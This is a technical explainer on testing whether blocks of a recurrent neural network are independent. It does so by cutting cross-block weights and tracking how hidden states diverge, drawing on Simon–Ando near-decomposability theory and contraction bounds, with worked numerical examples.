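# Cutting the connections between blocks of a recurrent network and measuring how its hidden states drift apart over time

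## What the test does and what it is meant to show

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time. At each step it combines the new element with a list of numbers left over from the step before, one number for each of its units. This list is the network's hidden state. The simplest recurrent networks follow the rule

$$h_{t+1} = f(W h_t + U x_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input, $U$ holds the input weights and $b$ is a constant offset. The recurrent matrix $W$ holds the connections between units: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies the value of unit $j$ on its way into unit $i$. The function $f$ acts on each unit separately. Common choices are tanh and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A readout then turns the hidden state into an answer, usually with one more matrix, $y_t = V h_t + c$. Whatever the network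 retains of earlier inputs sits in $h_t$, so $W$ governs its memory.

People who try to explain trained networks look for parts they can explain separately. In a recurrent network, an obvious candidate is a block, a group of hidden units with strong connections among themselves and weak connections to the other units. The test removes the weak connections between blocks and measures how far the hidden states drift from those of the original network as the sequence gets longer.

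### The matrix and the cut

Take a made-up network of four units, with units 1 and 2 in block A and units 3 and 4 in block B:

$$W=\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc}0.9&0.1&0.01&0\\0.1&0.9&0&0.01\\\hline 0.01&0&0.5&0.2\\0&0.01&0.2&0.5\end{array}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}W_{AA}&W_{AB}\\W_{BA}&W_{BB}\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal parts $W_{AA}$ and $W_{BB}$ hold the connections inside each block. The other two parts hold the cross-block weights (also called off-block weights): $W_{AB}$ runs from B into A, and $W_{BA}$ from A into B. Here they make up about 0.02% of the sum of the squared weights. Block A's update is

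$$h^A_{t+1} = f(W_{AA}h^A_t + W_{AB}h^B_t + U_A x_t + b_A)$$

and B enters it only through the second term. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, write the update of two coupled 100-unit sub-networks in this form.

The idea of such a matrix comes from economics. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, distinguished systems that split exactly into independent subsystems from "nearly decomposable" ones like the example, in which the entries outside the diagonal blocks are only close to zero.

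The test goes as follows.

1. Assign every hidden unit to a block.
2. Copy the trained network and set $W_{AB}$ and $W_{BA}$ to zero in the copy. Change nothing else and do not retrain. The original is the intact network, the copy is the cut network.
3. Start both from the same hidden state.
4. Feed both the same inputs. Let the cut network continue from its own earlier states (a free run) and never reset it to the intact ones.
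5. At every step, record the distance between the two hidden states, for instance $\lVert h_t-\hat h_t\rVert$ with the hat marking the cut network, and compare the outputs too. Plotting the distance against the step number, usually as an average over many input sequences, gives the divergence curve.

The horizon is the number of steps between the cut and the comparison. States that agree after 10 steps may not agree after 1,000, so the test produces a curve across horizons rather than a single number. An experimenter can cut the connections by zeroing them or by holding the signal from the other block at a chosen value (clamping), and the choice can change the result.

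No published study appears to carry out the whole procedure. Kononov, Tiselko and colleagues (2025) did part of it in *Population coding and self-organized ring attractors in recurrent neural networks*. They designated half of an 800-unit network as an input population and the other half as an output population, then trained the network to track a position on a ring from a velocity signal. After training, they removed the connections between the halves and ran each half alone from several starting bumps of activity. The bumps lasted a long time in the output half but decayed quickly in the input half. However, the isolated halves received no external input, and the study did not compare them with the intact network running on the same inputs. The result therefore shows what each half can do alone, but not how far the cut network would drift from the intact one during the task.

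Choosing the partition is hard when nobody has designed the blocks in advance, because single units may be the wrong pieces to sort. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes recurrent networks trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. Individual units responded to mixtures of motion, colour and context, but a linear decomposition of the hidden state into subspaces (directions that combine many units) separated these variables. Removing the motion or colour subspace mainly affected decisions about that feature. A partition by units could miss this modularity entirely.

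Changing coordinates before cutting may not fix this. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *ParaRNN* that essentially any recurrent matrix of even size lies arbitrarily close to one that a change of coordinates turns into independent two-by-two blocks. A split into pairs is therefore nearly always available in a purely linear network, and finding one is little evidence of what the network has learned. In a nonlinear network, $f$ acts on the original units rather than the new coordinates, so it can mix the blocks again at every step. Cai and colleagues note that the change of coordinates is in general exact only for linear activations.

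### Why an interpreter wants independent blocks

Reverse engineering a network, on the account in Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, requires simpler parts "that we can study in relative isolation". Independent blocks would meet that requirement about as well as anything could. If the cross-block weights are exactly zero, each block is a smaller recurrent network with its own weights, and Cai and colleagues show that the full hidden state is exactly the sum of the small networks' states, once each is padded with zeros to full length. A linear readout preserves the sum:

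$$y_t = V_A h^A_t + V_B h^B_t + c$$

An interpreter can explain A and B separately, then combine the two explanations. Separate blocks can also have far fewer weights to explain: a layer of 128 units has 16,384 recurrent weights, whereas 64 separate two-unit blocks have 256 in total. The state of each two-unit block can be plotted in two dimensions. Cai and colleagues build networks with this structure from the start and report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary recurrent networks on three tasks. The cutting test is meant for ordinary networks that have already been trained, when someone suspects they contain such blocks.

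Separate explanations of the sub-networks add up to an explanation of the whole network only if the readout also adds the sub-networks' outputs. In Béna and Goodman's 2021 network, the final answer comes from whichever sub-network has the largest output value. An explanation of the whole network would therefore have to include how the outputs are compared, even if there were no connections between the sub-networks.

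Two blocks are independent in this sense if neither influences the other, even if their activity is correlated. Unconnected blocks may still rise and fall together because they receive the same inputs. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes one modularity score from the recurrent weights and another from the correlations between units' activities. The correlation score could fail to separate two blocks that the cutting test would show to be fully independent.

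### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A report that two blocks are "nearly independent" could mean any of these:

- The cross-block weights are small.
- The hidden states stay close after the cut.
- The task output stays correct after the cut.

Even small cross-block weights can make the states separate when the connections are cut. For example, if a unit switches on permanently when its input exceeds 0.5 and it receives 0.495 from its own block, an extra 0.01 from another block turns it on, and without that input it stays off. The output can be wrong even when the states stay close. If the readout reports the sign of unit 1, values of 0.001 and −0.001 give opposite answers. The output can also stay correct when the cross-block weights are large. If the readout uses only block A, and A receives nothing from block B, the weights from A to B can be any size without affecting the answer.

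The claim about weights is the easiest to check, since it requires no runs, but it supports the least. Béna and Goodman's experiments give some idea of how little it supports. They gave each of two sub-networks its own handwritten digit and set a task that required the sub-networks to share one bit, namely whether their own digit was odd or even. They then varied the fraction of possible connections between the sub-networks and measured structural modularity with a score $Q$ that reaches 0.5 with no such connections. At $Q = 0.35$, which works out to about 18% of the possible cross-block connections, they found little or no specialization of each sub-network in its own digit. On two of their three measures, specialization began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$.

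These experiments are not a version of the cutting test, because $Q$ counts connections but ignores their strength, and specialization differs from closeness of states. They are still a good reason not to infer function from a weight matrix. Béna and Goodman (2025) later report in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that specialization changes over the course of a run, so a correct verdict at one time step may not hold at another.

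Closeness after the cut can also mislead, because removing all the cross-block weights together can hide effects that cancel. Suppose two units in B carry the same signal and connect to a unit in A with weights of +0.5 and −0.5. Zeroing both weights changes nothing, even though zeroing either one alone changes a lot. Braun and colleagues, who work on language models rather than recurrent networks, guard against this by requiring that the output stay about the same when supposedly unimportant components are removed in any combination. For blocks, the problem arises mostly with new inputs, where the two units in B may stop carrying the same signal. Their effects then no longer cancel, and A depends on B.

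### Mutual independence and one-way dependence

Setting both $W_{AB}$ and $W_{BA}$ to zero leaves a block-diagonal matrix, in which neither block affects the other. If only $W_{BA}$ is zero, the matrix is block-triangular. A then has no influence on B, so an interpreter can study B alone, but A still receives signals from B and cannot be understood without them. Cutting the remaining connections leaves B's states unchanged, and all of the divergence appears in A. The cutting test reveals this pattern only if the experimenter records the distance separately for each block.

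Some networks have this structure by design. In the Clockwork RNN (Koutník, Greff and colleagues, *A Clockwork RNN*, 2014), each group of units updates at its own fixed interval, and connections between groups run only from slower groups to faster ones. The slowest group therefore depends only on itself and the external input, while the fastest receives signals from all the others. Kononov and colleagues trained a second version of their ring network without the connections from the output half back to the input half, so the input half is the one an interpreter could study alone.

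Training can also produce a nearly block-triangular matrix when no one has imposed that structure. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of very small trained models, includes a 16-unit ReLU network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units. The sum of their values is approximately the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Units 6 and 7 take their recurrent input mainly from units 2 and 4, and unit 1 takes its from those four. The units have to be explained in that order, because understanding unit 6 requires knowing what units 2 and 4 compute.

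ARC's account treats the weak incoming weights as zero. ARC acknowledges that it has not dealt with the resulting error, and that this error matters more for the more complex units. Most of the remaining 11 units have denser connections, and the account does not cover them. A cutting test on units 2 and 4 would measure the error directly, but only over short horizons, because the sequences are ten numbers long.

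### The same weights act at every step

In an ordinary feedforward network, each layer has its own weights, so a change to one layer's weights enters the computation once. A recurrent network unrolled over time is also a feedforward network, but *How to Train Your Wide Neural Network Without Backprop* (2021) points out that its layers all share the same recurrent weights, $W$. A cut in $W$ therefore applies at every time step. *Complexity without chaos* (2012) raises the same difficulty for training: all the weights are "being used" throughout a run, so changing them tends to alter the network's dynamics drastically. Cutting a connection sets its weight to zero, so it can have the same effect.

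The algebra is short. Write $W = D + E$, with the diagonal blocks in $D$ and the cross-block weights in $E$. Before $f$ acts, the intact and the cut network differ at each step by

$$E h_t + D(h_t - \hat h_t)$$

The first term is the cross-block input that the cut network does not receive at this step. The second is the gap left over from earlier steps, passed again through the weights inside the blocks. The total can be large even when the first term is negligible, because the second term can preserve old errors while new ones are added.

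The four-unit example illustrates this, though its numbers don't come from a trained network. Here $f$ leaves its argument unchanged, $W_{BA}$ is zero, and a constant input of 0.3 to each unit of B holds both units at 1. Block A starts at zero and has no input of its own, so it stays at zero in the cut network. In the intact network, each unit of A gains 0.01 per step from B and loses nothing, because the weights inside A add up to 1 along each row. The gap between the two networks in each unit of A is therefore 0.1 after 10 steps and 1 after 100, when it matches the activity of each unit in B. If A had B's internal weights instead, the gap would level off at about 0.033, even with the same cross-block weights.

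## Linear theory: why weak links can be ignored at first and not later

The gap in the four-unit example kept growing because B's small contributions to A accumulated and nothing removed them. That example was linear, since $f$ was the identity, and linear systems have an exact theory of when weak links begin to matter. Ando and Simon developed it to justify economists' common practice of studying one part of an economy as if its weak links to the rest did not exist.

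### The Simon–Ando theorem

The theorem concerns a system that runs by itself under a fixed matrix:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad A = A^* + \varepsilon C$$

Here $A^*$ is block-diagonal, $C$ is an arbitrary matrix, and the small number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the links. In the notation of the cutting test, $A^*$ corresponds to $D$ and $\varepsilon C$ to $E$.

An eigenvector is a pattern of activity that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor per step. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.5 halves at every step, while one with eigenvalue 0.99 takes about 69 steps to halve. The latter is called a slow mode, and it fades slowly enough to carry memory. Each eigenvector of $A^*$ can be chosen to lie within a single block. Weak links change the patterns and eigenvalues only slightly, but $t$ steps rescale a pattern by $\lambda^t$, so a small change in $\lambda$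 compounds. Two patterns that start at the same size, with eigenvalues 1.00 and 0.99, differ in size by 1% after one step and by a factor of 2.7 after 100.

Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, apply the theorem to evolving populations and divide a run into four stages:

1. Until a time $T_0$, each block works through its own fast patterns, almost as if it were alone.
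2. From $T_0$ to $T_1$, each block has settled into its slowest pattern, and the links still hardly matter.
3. From $T_1$ to $T_2$, the links change how much activity each block holds, while the activity inside a block keeps the shape of that slowest pattern.
4. After $T_2$, the slowest pattern of the whole system takes over.

A standard illustration is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. During those days, one thermometer per room is enough to measure the temperature of every cubicle.

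The thermometer corresponds to the second half of the theorem. From the third stage on, a much smaller system with one variable per block describes the whole. In the version that Shpak and colleagues give, the variable $X_I$ is the total activity of block $I$, and the small matrix has the entries

$$\hat A_{IJ} = \sum_{i \in I}\sum_{j \in J} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the share of unit $j$ in the slowest pattern of block $J$. They point out that splitting a system and summarizing it are separate matters. Before $T_0$ the blocks run separately, but one number cannot describe a block. After $T_1$ one number is enough, but the blocks no longer run separately.

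*Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem for Markov chains, systems in which probability moves between states at fixed rates. For any error tolerance, there is a link strength and a time $T$ such that, if the links are no stronger than that, the error of the separated blocks stays within the tolerance until $T$. The error of the block totals computed from the small matrix stays within it at all times.

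The long-run half of the theorem does not justify cutting the links, because the small matrix still contains them, added up over the units of each block. An interpreter who relies on this matrix still has to explain how the blocks exchange activity in total, but not unit by unit.

### A worked example in which the link holds the memory

Consider a made-up linear network of two blocks with one unit each. At every step, each unit keeps 0.99 of its value and passes 0.01 of it to the other:

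$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.99&0.01\\0.01&0.99\end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_0=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern (1, 1), with both units equal, has eigenvalue 1.00. The pattern (1, −1), with the units opposed, has eigenvalue 0.98. The starting state is half of each, so the intact network follows

$$h^1_t = \tfrac12(1+0.98^t), \qquad h^2_t=\tfrac12(1-0.98^t)$$

The cut network has the eigenvalue 0.99 twice. Its first unit follows $0.99^t$ and its second stays at zero.

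| Step | Unit 1, intact | Unit 1, cut | Unit 2, intact | Unit 2, cut | Total, intact | Total, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.904 | 0.091 | 0 | 1 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.566 | 0.366 | 0.434 | 0 | 1 | 0.366 |
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 |

At step 10, the cut has changed unit 1 by only 0.004, so it looks harmless if only that unit is measured, but it has already changed unit 2 by 0.091. Unit 2 loses the signal that would have crossed the link once, which is scaled by one factor of 0.01, while unit 1 loses only the signal that would have crossed and come back, which is scaled by two. Over more steps, the signal has more opportunities to cross, and these small factors gradually stop keeping the errors small.

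The intact network preserves the starting total indefinitely because whatever one unit loses, the other gains. After the cut, each unit still loses 1% of its value per step but receives nothing from the other, so the total decays. The lasting memory therefore depends on the link. An interpreter who studied the two blocks separately would find that each unit loses half its value every 69 steps, and would see no sign that the connected pair preserves its total.

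The outcome also depends on what happens to the activity that used to cross between blocks. If the experimenter returns the missing 0.01 to the unit that sent it, each unit keeps all of its value. The total is then right at every step, but unit 1 stays at 1 when it should fall to 0.566 by step 100. For a Markov chain, the natural $A^*$ is of this kind, because probabilities must add up to one inside each block. Yu and colleagues state the short-run result for blocks with the links simply removed, which matches the cutting test. Both versions track the intact network at first, but by step 100 unit 1 is too high at 1 if the activity is returned and too low at 0.366 if the links are simply removed.

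### Proportions can stay right while totals drift

With one unit per block, there are no proportions within a block, and the small matrix $\hat A$ is just $W$. This example therefore uses two units per block. Each unit keeps 0.69 of its value and passes 0.30 to its partner and 0.01 to one unit of the other block. The first unit of block A starts at 1, and all other units start at zero.

The two units of A exchange activity quickly. By step 5 they hold 0.481 and 0.471, and from then on they are practically equal. The block totals match the table above exactly, so at step 100 each unit of A holds 0.283 in the intact network and 0.183 in the cut one. Activity inside A is split evenly in both networks, although the cut block holds about a third less than the intact one. By step 500 it holds almost 99% less, and the split is still even.

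Strong connections inside a block fix the proportions among its variables long before the weak links between blocks have much effect. The weak links then change the block's total slowly enough for the strong connections to keep restoring those proportions. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, note that the variables inside a set move proportionally even before the full system settles, so one index can represent them all. Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, describe the same sequence, in which each block first reaches a fixed pattern multiplied by a constant, and then the multiplier begins to change while the pattern stays, a phase they call middle-run evolution. They use this behavior to find unknown blocks in data by looking for elements whose values stay nearly equal as they drift.

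The cutting test can therefore miss the change completely if it measures only direction. Cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length, is 1, its maximum, for block A at step 500. Computing it on the full state helps in this run, because block B is active in one network and silent in the other, but it does not help from every starting state. If the two-unit network begins at (0.5, 0.5), the intact network stays there, while the cut network shrinks to (0.183, 0.183) by step 100 and (0.003, 0.003) by step 500, always in the same direction. A readout of which unit is larger would not detect this change, but a readout of the total would be wrong by a factor of about 150 at step 500.

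### How weak is "sufficiently weak"

Simon and Ando's theorem establishes that some non-zero link strength is small enough, but it doesn't give a number. Fisher and Ando explain that "sufficiently weak" depends on the standard of approximation. Any standard short of exact agreement can be met with some non-zero link strength, and a stricter standard requires weaker links.

In a trained network, the link strengths are already fixed, so the experimenter has to find out how long the approximation lasts. In the two-unit example, the cut network's total stays within 0.1 of the correct value for 10 steps. With links ten times weaker (0.999 kept, 0.001 passed), it stays that close for 105 steps. The number of usable steps is roughly inversely proportional to the link strength, and Yu and colleagues place the changeover at about the same point in their example.

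Link strength alone is not enough to predict the error, however, because links have to be weak compared with the mixing inside blocks. Yu and colleagues give a four-state case in which the links are weak in absolute terms but the connections inside the blocks are weaker still. In each block, only one state has an exit to the other block. As an illustration, suppose the exit rate is 0.01 per step and the exchange rate inside each block is 0.0001. If everything starts in the first block's exit state, about 63% has moved to the second block after 100 steps. If everything starts in the first block's other state, less than 1% has. Both starts have the same block totals, so no system with one variable per block can get both right.

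For Markov chains, Courtois (1975) shows in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the maximum coupling $\varepsilon$ between blocks and on the blocks' indecomposability and conditioning. *Reduction of Markov Chains using a Value-of-Information-Based Approach* (2019) defines $\varepsilon$ as the largest total probability with which any one state moves outside its block. By that measure, the coupling in the first four-unit matrix of the previous section is 0.01, although its cross-block weights make up only 0.02% of the squared weights. Truffet (1997) reports in *Near Complete Decomposability* that the error of Courtois's aggregation method is of order $\varepsilon$, so halving the coupling roughly halves the error. Courtois also derives a procedure for estimates in $\varepsilon^2$.

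Indecomposability is, roughly, how far a block is from splitting up further, which is what went wrong in the case with slow exchange inside the blocks. Conditioning describes how much a small change in a matrix's entries moves its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. A made-up linear network shows how much this can matter. Block A has two units, each of which keeps 0.9 of its value, and the second feeds the first with a weight of 10. Block B is one unit that also keeps 0.9. Add a weight of 0.01 from A's first unit to B, and another of 0.01 from B to A's second unit. These close a loop with a product of $10 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.001$, and the eigenvalues now satisfy

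$$(\lambda - 0.9)^3 = 0.001$$

so the largest is 1.0. The cut network has only the eigenvalue 0.9, and its activity eventually dies out. The intact network has a memory that never fades. If the weight inside A were 0.01 instead of 10, the same links would raise the largest eigenvalue only to 0.91. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so a Markov chain could not contain a weight of 10. Nothing rules one out in a recurrent network, which makes it riskier there to judge a cut by the size of the links.

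Near-decomposability alone does not improve the guarantees either. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) takes a general bound on the error of summarizing a chain by block totals and constructs a nearly decomposable chain whose error equals that bound, so a better bound would need stricter conditions.

Yu and colleagues call one such condition severability. For a given block and number of steps, severability is the average of two scores between 0 and 1. Retention is the probability that a random walker starting in the block has not left it, and mixing measures how little the walker's position depends on where in the block it started. If severability is close to 1 at step $T$, the block's influence on its surroundings is negligible until $T$, and a single variable can replace the block afterwards. The error is on the order of one minus the severability,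 with a constant that depends on the number of states but not on the individual entries. The same idea could be applied to a recurrent network with non-negative weights, after rescaling, but trained networks usually have weights of mixed sign, which do not describe a random walk.

### Whether a weight crosses blocks depends on the coordinates

In the two-unit example, replace the two unit values with their sum and their difference:

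$$s_t = h^1_t+h^2_t, \qquad d_t = h^1_t-h^2_t$$

In these coordinates, the same network follows $s_{t+1} = 1.00\,s_t$ and $d_{t+1}=0.98\,d_t$. Its two blocks are not connected, so an experimenter would have no link to cut. The memory that previously depended on the link is now in the sum block alone.

The matrix of any linear recurrence can be written in real Jordan form, $W = BJB^{-1}$, where $J$ is block-diagonal. Li (2025), in *Unraveling Recurrent Dynamics*, uses this form to separate a recurrent network's dynamics into elementary parts. A real eigenvalue normally gives a block of size one, whose activity decays exponentially. A pair of complex eigenvalues gives a block of size two, whose activity rotates as it shrinks, producing a damped wave. Larger blocks can occur when eigenvalues repeat. The blocks are seldom all real and of size one. For a $d \times d$ matrix of independent standard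 normal entries, Li gives the probability of this as at most $1/2^{d(d-1)/4}$, which is one in eight for four units. In networks trained to classify images of digits from pixels shown one at a time in scrambled order, Li finds that most blocks produce damped waves.

Whether two blocks of a linear network are nearly independent therefore depends on the chosen coordinates as well as on the network. Describing them as nearly independent can still be useful if there is a reason to prefer those coordinates, for instance because the readout or the inputs are aligned with them.

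Nonlinear units give a reason to define blocks in terms of the original units. Suppose two units have the values (1, −1) just before the activation function, so their sum is 0 and their difference is 2. ReLU turns these values into (1, 0), with a sum of 1 and a difference of 1. The new sum depends on the old difference, so the sum and difference no longer form separate blocks. The meaning of "cross-block" therefore no longer depends on the analyst's choice of coordinates.

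The rewriting also fails when the matrix changes with the input. An ordinary input term $Ux_t$ isn't a problem, because it can be expressed in the new coordinates too. However, gated networks such as LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) multiply parts of the old state by factors that depend on the current input, so each step in effect has its own matrix. Usually no single $B$ separates all of these matrices. For example, one input might produce the two-unit matrix above, and another a matrix that keeps 0.99 of unit 1 and 0.5 of unit 2. No $B$ works for both, because the first matrix separates only into the sum and difference of the units and the second only into the original units.

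In that case, eigenvalues also no longer indicate how long memory lasts. For example, one 2×2 matrix has 0.5 in both diagonal entries, 2 above the diagonal and 0 below it, and a second matrix has the 2 and the 0 swapped. Each has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, so activity would eventually fade if either matrix were applied repeatedly. When the two alternate, one pattern of activity grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps.

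### Which assumptions a trained network breaks

Simon and Ando's system receives no input after the start, whereas a recurrent network receives one at every step. If the network is linear, their analysis still applies, because each input can be treated as the start of a separate run, and the total gap is the sum of the gaps from all the runs. The late error can then become serious. If the two-unit network starts at zero and its first unit receives an input of 1 at each step, the intact network's total after 500 inputs is 500 and the cut network's is about 99, because the cut network has lost most of the older inputs.

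The partition is a harder problem. The theorem requires that each unit belong to exactly one block and that all blocks settle internally before the links matter. Yu and colleagues argue that there is little reason for a large, heterogeneous network to become this uniform by itself. Their method lets a unit belong to several components or to none. In the AlgZoo network, most of the units that ARC left unexplained have dense connections, and it isn't obvious that they belong to any block.

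One variable per block is also too few for many trained networks. That summary works when each block has one slow mode that outlasts the rest. Kononov and colleagues' output population holds a bump of activity that can sit at different positions on a ring, and its total activity doesn't reveal where the bump is. A long-run description of such a block therefore has to include the bump's position, which weak links can change as well as the total activity.

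Practically every trained network of the kind described here breaks the assumption of linearity. Fisher and Ando wrote that, strictly, the theorems were known only for linear relations, but that at least one important class of nonlinear systems had since turned out to behave similarly. *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) covers the long-run behaviour of that class, which models prices in an economy where doubling all inputs doubles output. A tanh unit doesn't scale this way because its output can never exceed 1.

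Near a steady state, a smooth nonlinear system behaves almost linearly, so linear theory can still be useful. Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated power grid made of three copies of a smaller grid joined by a few lines. They used a linear random walk to find the components, then replaced one component with a single variable and ran the full nonlinear equations. The reduced model followed the original much more closely when the component was one of the three copies than when it was an arbitrary part of the grid. The runs started with equal angles inside each component, which favours a one-variable summary, and the test replaced a component instead of cutting its links. The result is still evidence that linear analysis can pick out the right blocks in a nonlinear system.

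The linear theory is not guaranteed to hold far from a steady state or over long runs. For example, it predicts that the intact two-unit network, started at (0.5, 0.5), stays there. If the network uses tanh, however, each step shrinks the values slightly, and by step 500 each unit has fallen to about 0.05, compared with about 0.001 in the cut network. The gap between the two networks is therefore about a tenth of what the linear theory predicts, because the intact network's state also decays.

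## Nonlinear theory: how the error grows from step to step

A trained network that receives new input at every step may never come near a steady state, where linear theory would apply. The gap between the intact and cut networks still has an upper limit after any number of steps, but this limit is less precise than the linear estimate.

### An upper limit on the gap

Let $e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat h_t\rVert$ be the gap at step $t$. Just before the activation function, the two networks differ by $E h_t + D(h_t-\hat h_t)$, because the external input and the offset are the same in both and cancel. Tanh and ReLU never have a slope above 1, so they cannot move two numbers further apart. The gap after the activation function is therefore no larger than the gap before it:

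$$e_{t+1} \le \rho\, e_t + \delta$$

Here $\rho$ is the norm of $D$, the largest factor by which $D$ can lengthen any vector, and $\delta$ is an upper limit on $\lVert E h_t\rVert$, the size of the input that the cut removes. Both networks start from the same state, so the limit is $\delta$ after one step, $\delta + \rho\delta$ after two, and after $T$ steps

$$e_T \le \delta\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{T-1}) = \delta\,\frac{1-\rho^T}{1-\rho}$$

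If $\rho = 1$, the sum is simply $\delta T$.

The derivation uses standard results. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, derive the $\rho e_t$ term for two copies of one tanh network in different states, and also bound how far a change in weights can move the state in one step. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) proves the summed formula, up to a constant, for any system with $\rho$ below 1 and a bounded disturbance. The formula applies to cutting blocks apart, which neither work studies, because the removed input is a bounded disturbance.

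An experimenter can find $\rho$ and $\delta$ without running the cut network, computing $\rho$ from the weights and $\delta$ from the values of $\lVert E h_t\rVert$ in a run of the intact network. With tanh units, $\delta$ also has a bound that holds for all inputs. Every value lies between −1 and 1, so the state of $n$ units has length at most $\sqrt n$, and $\delta$ is at most $\lVert E\rVert\sqrt n$. For the four-unit matrix at the start, this bound is 0.02. ReLU values have no such limit, so a $\delta$ measured on some runs applies only to those runs.

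The recursion also holds for each block separately:

$$e^A_{t+1} \le \lVert W_{AA}\rVert\, e^A_t + \lVert W_{AB}h^B_t\rVert$$

Only the intact value of B appears on the right-hand side, so after a full cut B's error cannot affect A. In the four-unit matrix, the norm is 1.0 for block A and 0.7 for block B. Because B's norm is below 1, its error must level off if the removed input stays bounded, while A's error may keep growing.

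Errors pass between blocks if the experimenter cuts the connections in only one direction. Suppose the experimenter cuts only the connections from A into B, and B's gap levels off at 0.1. B still sends signals to A, and these carry B's error. If $\lVert W_{AB}\rVert$ is 0.5 and $\lVert W_{AA}\rVert$ is 0.9, the upper bound on A's gap is $0.5 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 0.5$. A may then end up with a larger error than B, even though none of A's incoming connections were cut.

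### Three values of ρ

With $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives these upper limits on the gap:

| Step | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 26 |
| 200 | 0.100 | 2.00 | 3,458 |

When $\rho$ is 0.9, the old gap shrinks by a tenth at every step. At a gap of 0.1 it shrinks by 0.01, which equals the new error, so the limit stops rising. When $\rho$ is 1, the old gap doesn't shrink, and the limit grows by 0.01 a step. When $\rho$ is 1.05, old errors grow even if no new ones arrive, and the error from the first step alone can reach 1.25 by step 100. In a tanh network the gap can't grow forever, because two states of $n$ units are at most $2\sqrt n$ apart. For 100 units this maximum is 20, and the limit for $\rho = 1.05$ gives no information once it passes 20, at about step 95.

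At step 10 the three limits differ by at most a factor of two, so it would be hard to tell these cases apart with a ten-step test. At step 200 their values differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

A gap that levels off can still be large. In the two-unit linear example, where the link held the memory, $\rho$ is 0.99 and $\delta$ is 0.01, so the upper limit on the gap levels off at 1, the length of the starting state. The actual gap settles at about 0.71, and by then the cut network has lost everything it stored.

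These numbers are upper limits, and the real gap can be much smaller. If $\rho$ is 1 but the removed input changes sign at random, the errors partly cancel, and a typical gap in a single unit after 100 steps is about 0.1 instead of 1. Activation functions also shrink errors. A tanh unit with an output of 0.9 has a slope of 0.19, so it passes on less than a fifth of a small gap, and a ReLU unit that is off in both networks passes on nothing. Finally, the norm measures the most that $D$ can stretch any error, and the actual error may lie in a direction that $D$ stretches less.

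### Contraction

A system is contracting if any two of its states move closer at every step when they receive the same input. *RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) loosely describes such a system as one that forgets its initial conditions exponentially quickly. A tanh or ReLU network with $\rho$ below 1 is contracting, which is the case where the gap levels off.

A network with $\rho$ above 1 can still be contracting under a different measure of distance. For example, if each of two units in a block keeps half of its value, and the second feeds into the first with a weight of 2, the block's norm is about 2.1. The simple formula then allows the gap to more than double at every step. If differences in the second unit count ten times as heavily, the norm is about 0.61, for tanh and ReLU units as well as linear ones, so the block is contracting. Converting the new distance back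 into the old one introduces a constant factor, here 10, so the gap can reach at most $10\delta/(1-0.61)$, or about $26\delta$. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) states this form of the limit, with a constant that depends on how unevenly the new measure weights different directions.

Contraction limits the error from a cut, but it also limits memory. Miller and Hardt prove that in a contracting network, distant inputs have almost no effect on the state. If the contraction factor is 0.9 and one input can move the state by at most 1, all inputs more than 66 steps old together change the state by at most 0.01. A network that has to remember something for 1,000 steps therefore cannot contract this fast in the direction that stores it. Any error the cut introduces in that direction also persists. Small errors are therefore most likely to build up in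 the blocks that carry long memories, which are the ones an interpreter most wants to understand.

How often this matters depends on the task. Miller and Hardt trained ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs on language, music and slot-filling tasks, and none of the unconstrained networks met their strict condition for contraction. They then searched for the pairs of hidden states that separated most, using only input sequences from the data. Even the worst pairs they found had moved closer after about 80 steps in a character-level language model and about 100 in a word-level one. When they forced the ordinary networks to contract during training, word-level performance hardly changed (a perplexity of 143.5 against 146.7, where lower is better). The LSTMs did worse when constrained, at 113.2 against 95.7, perhaps because their conditions were stricter than necessary. On these tasks a cut would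 plausibly cause an error that levels off, even though one would expect explosive growth from the norms alone. But the experiments did not test cuts between blocks, and language models of this kind may have needed little long-term memory.

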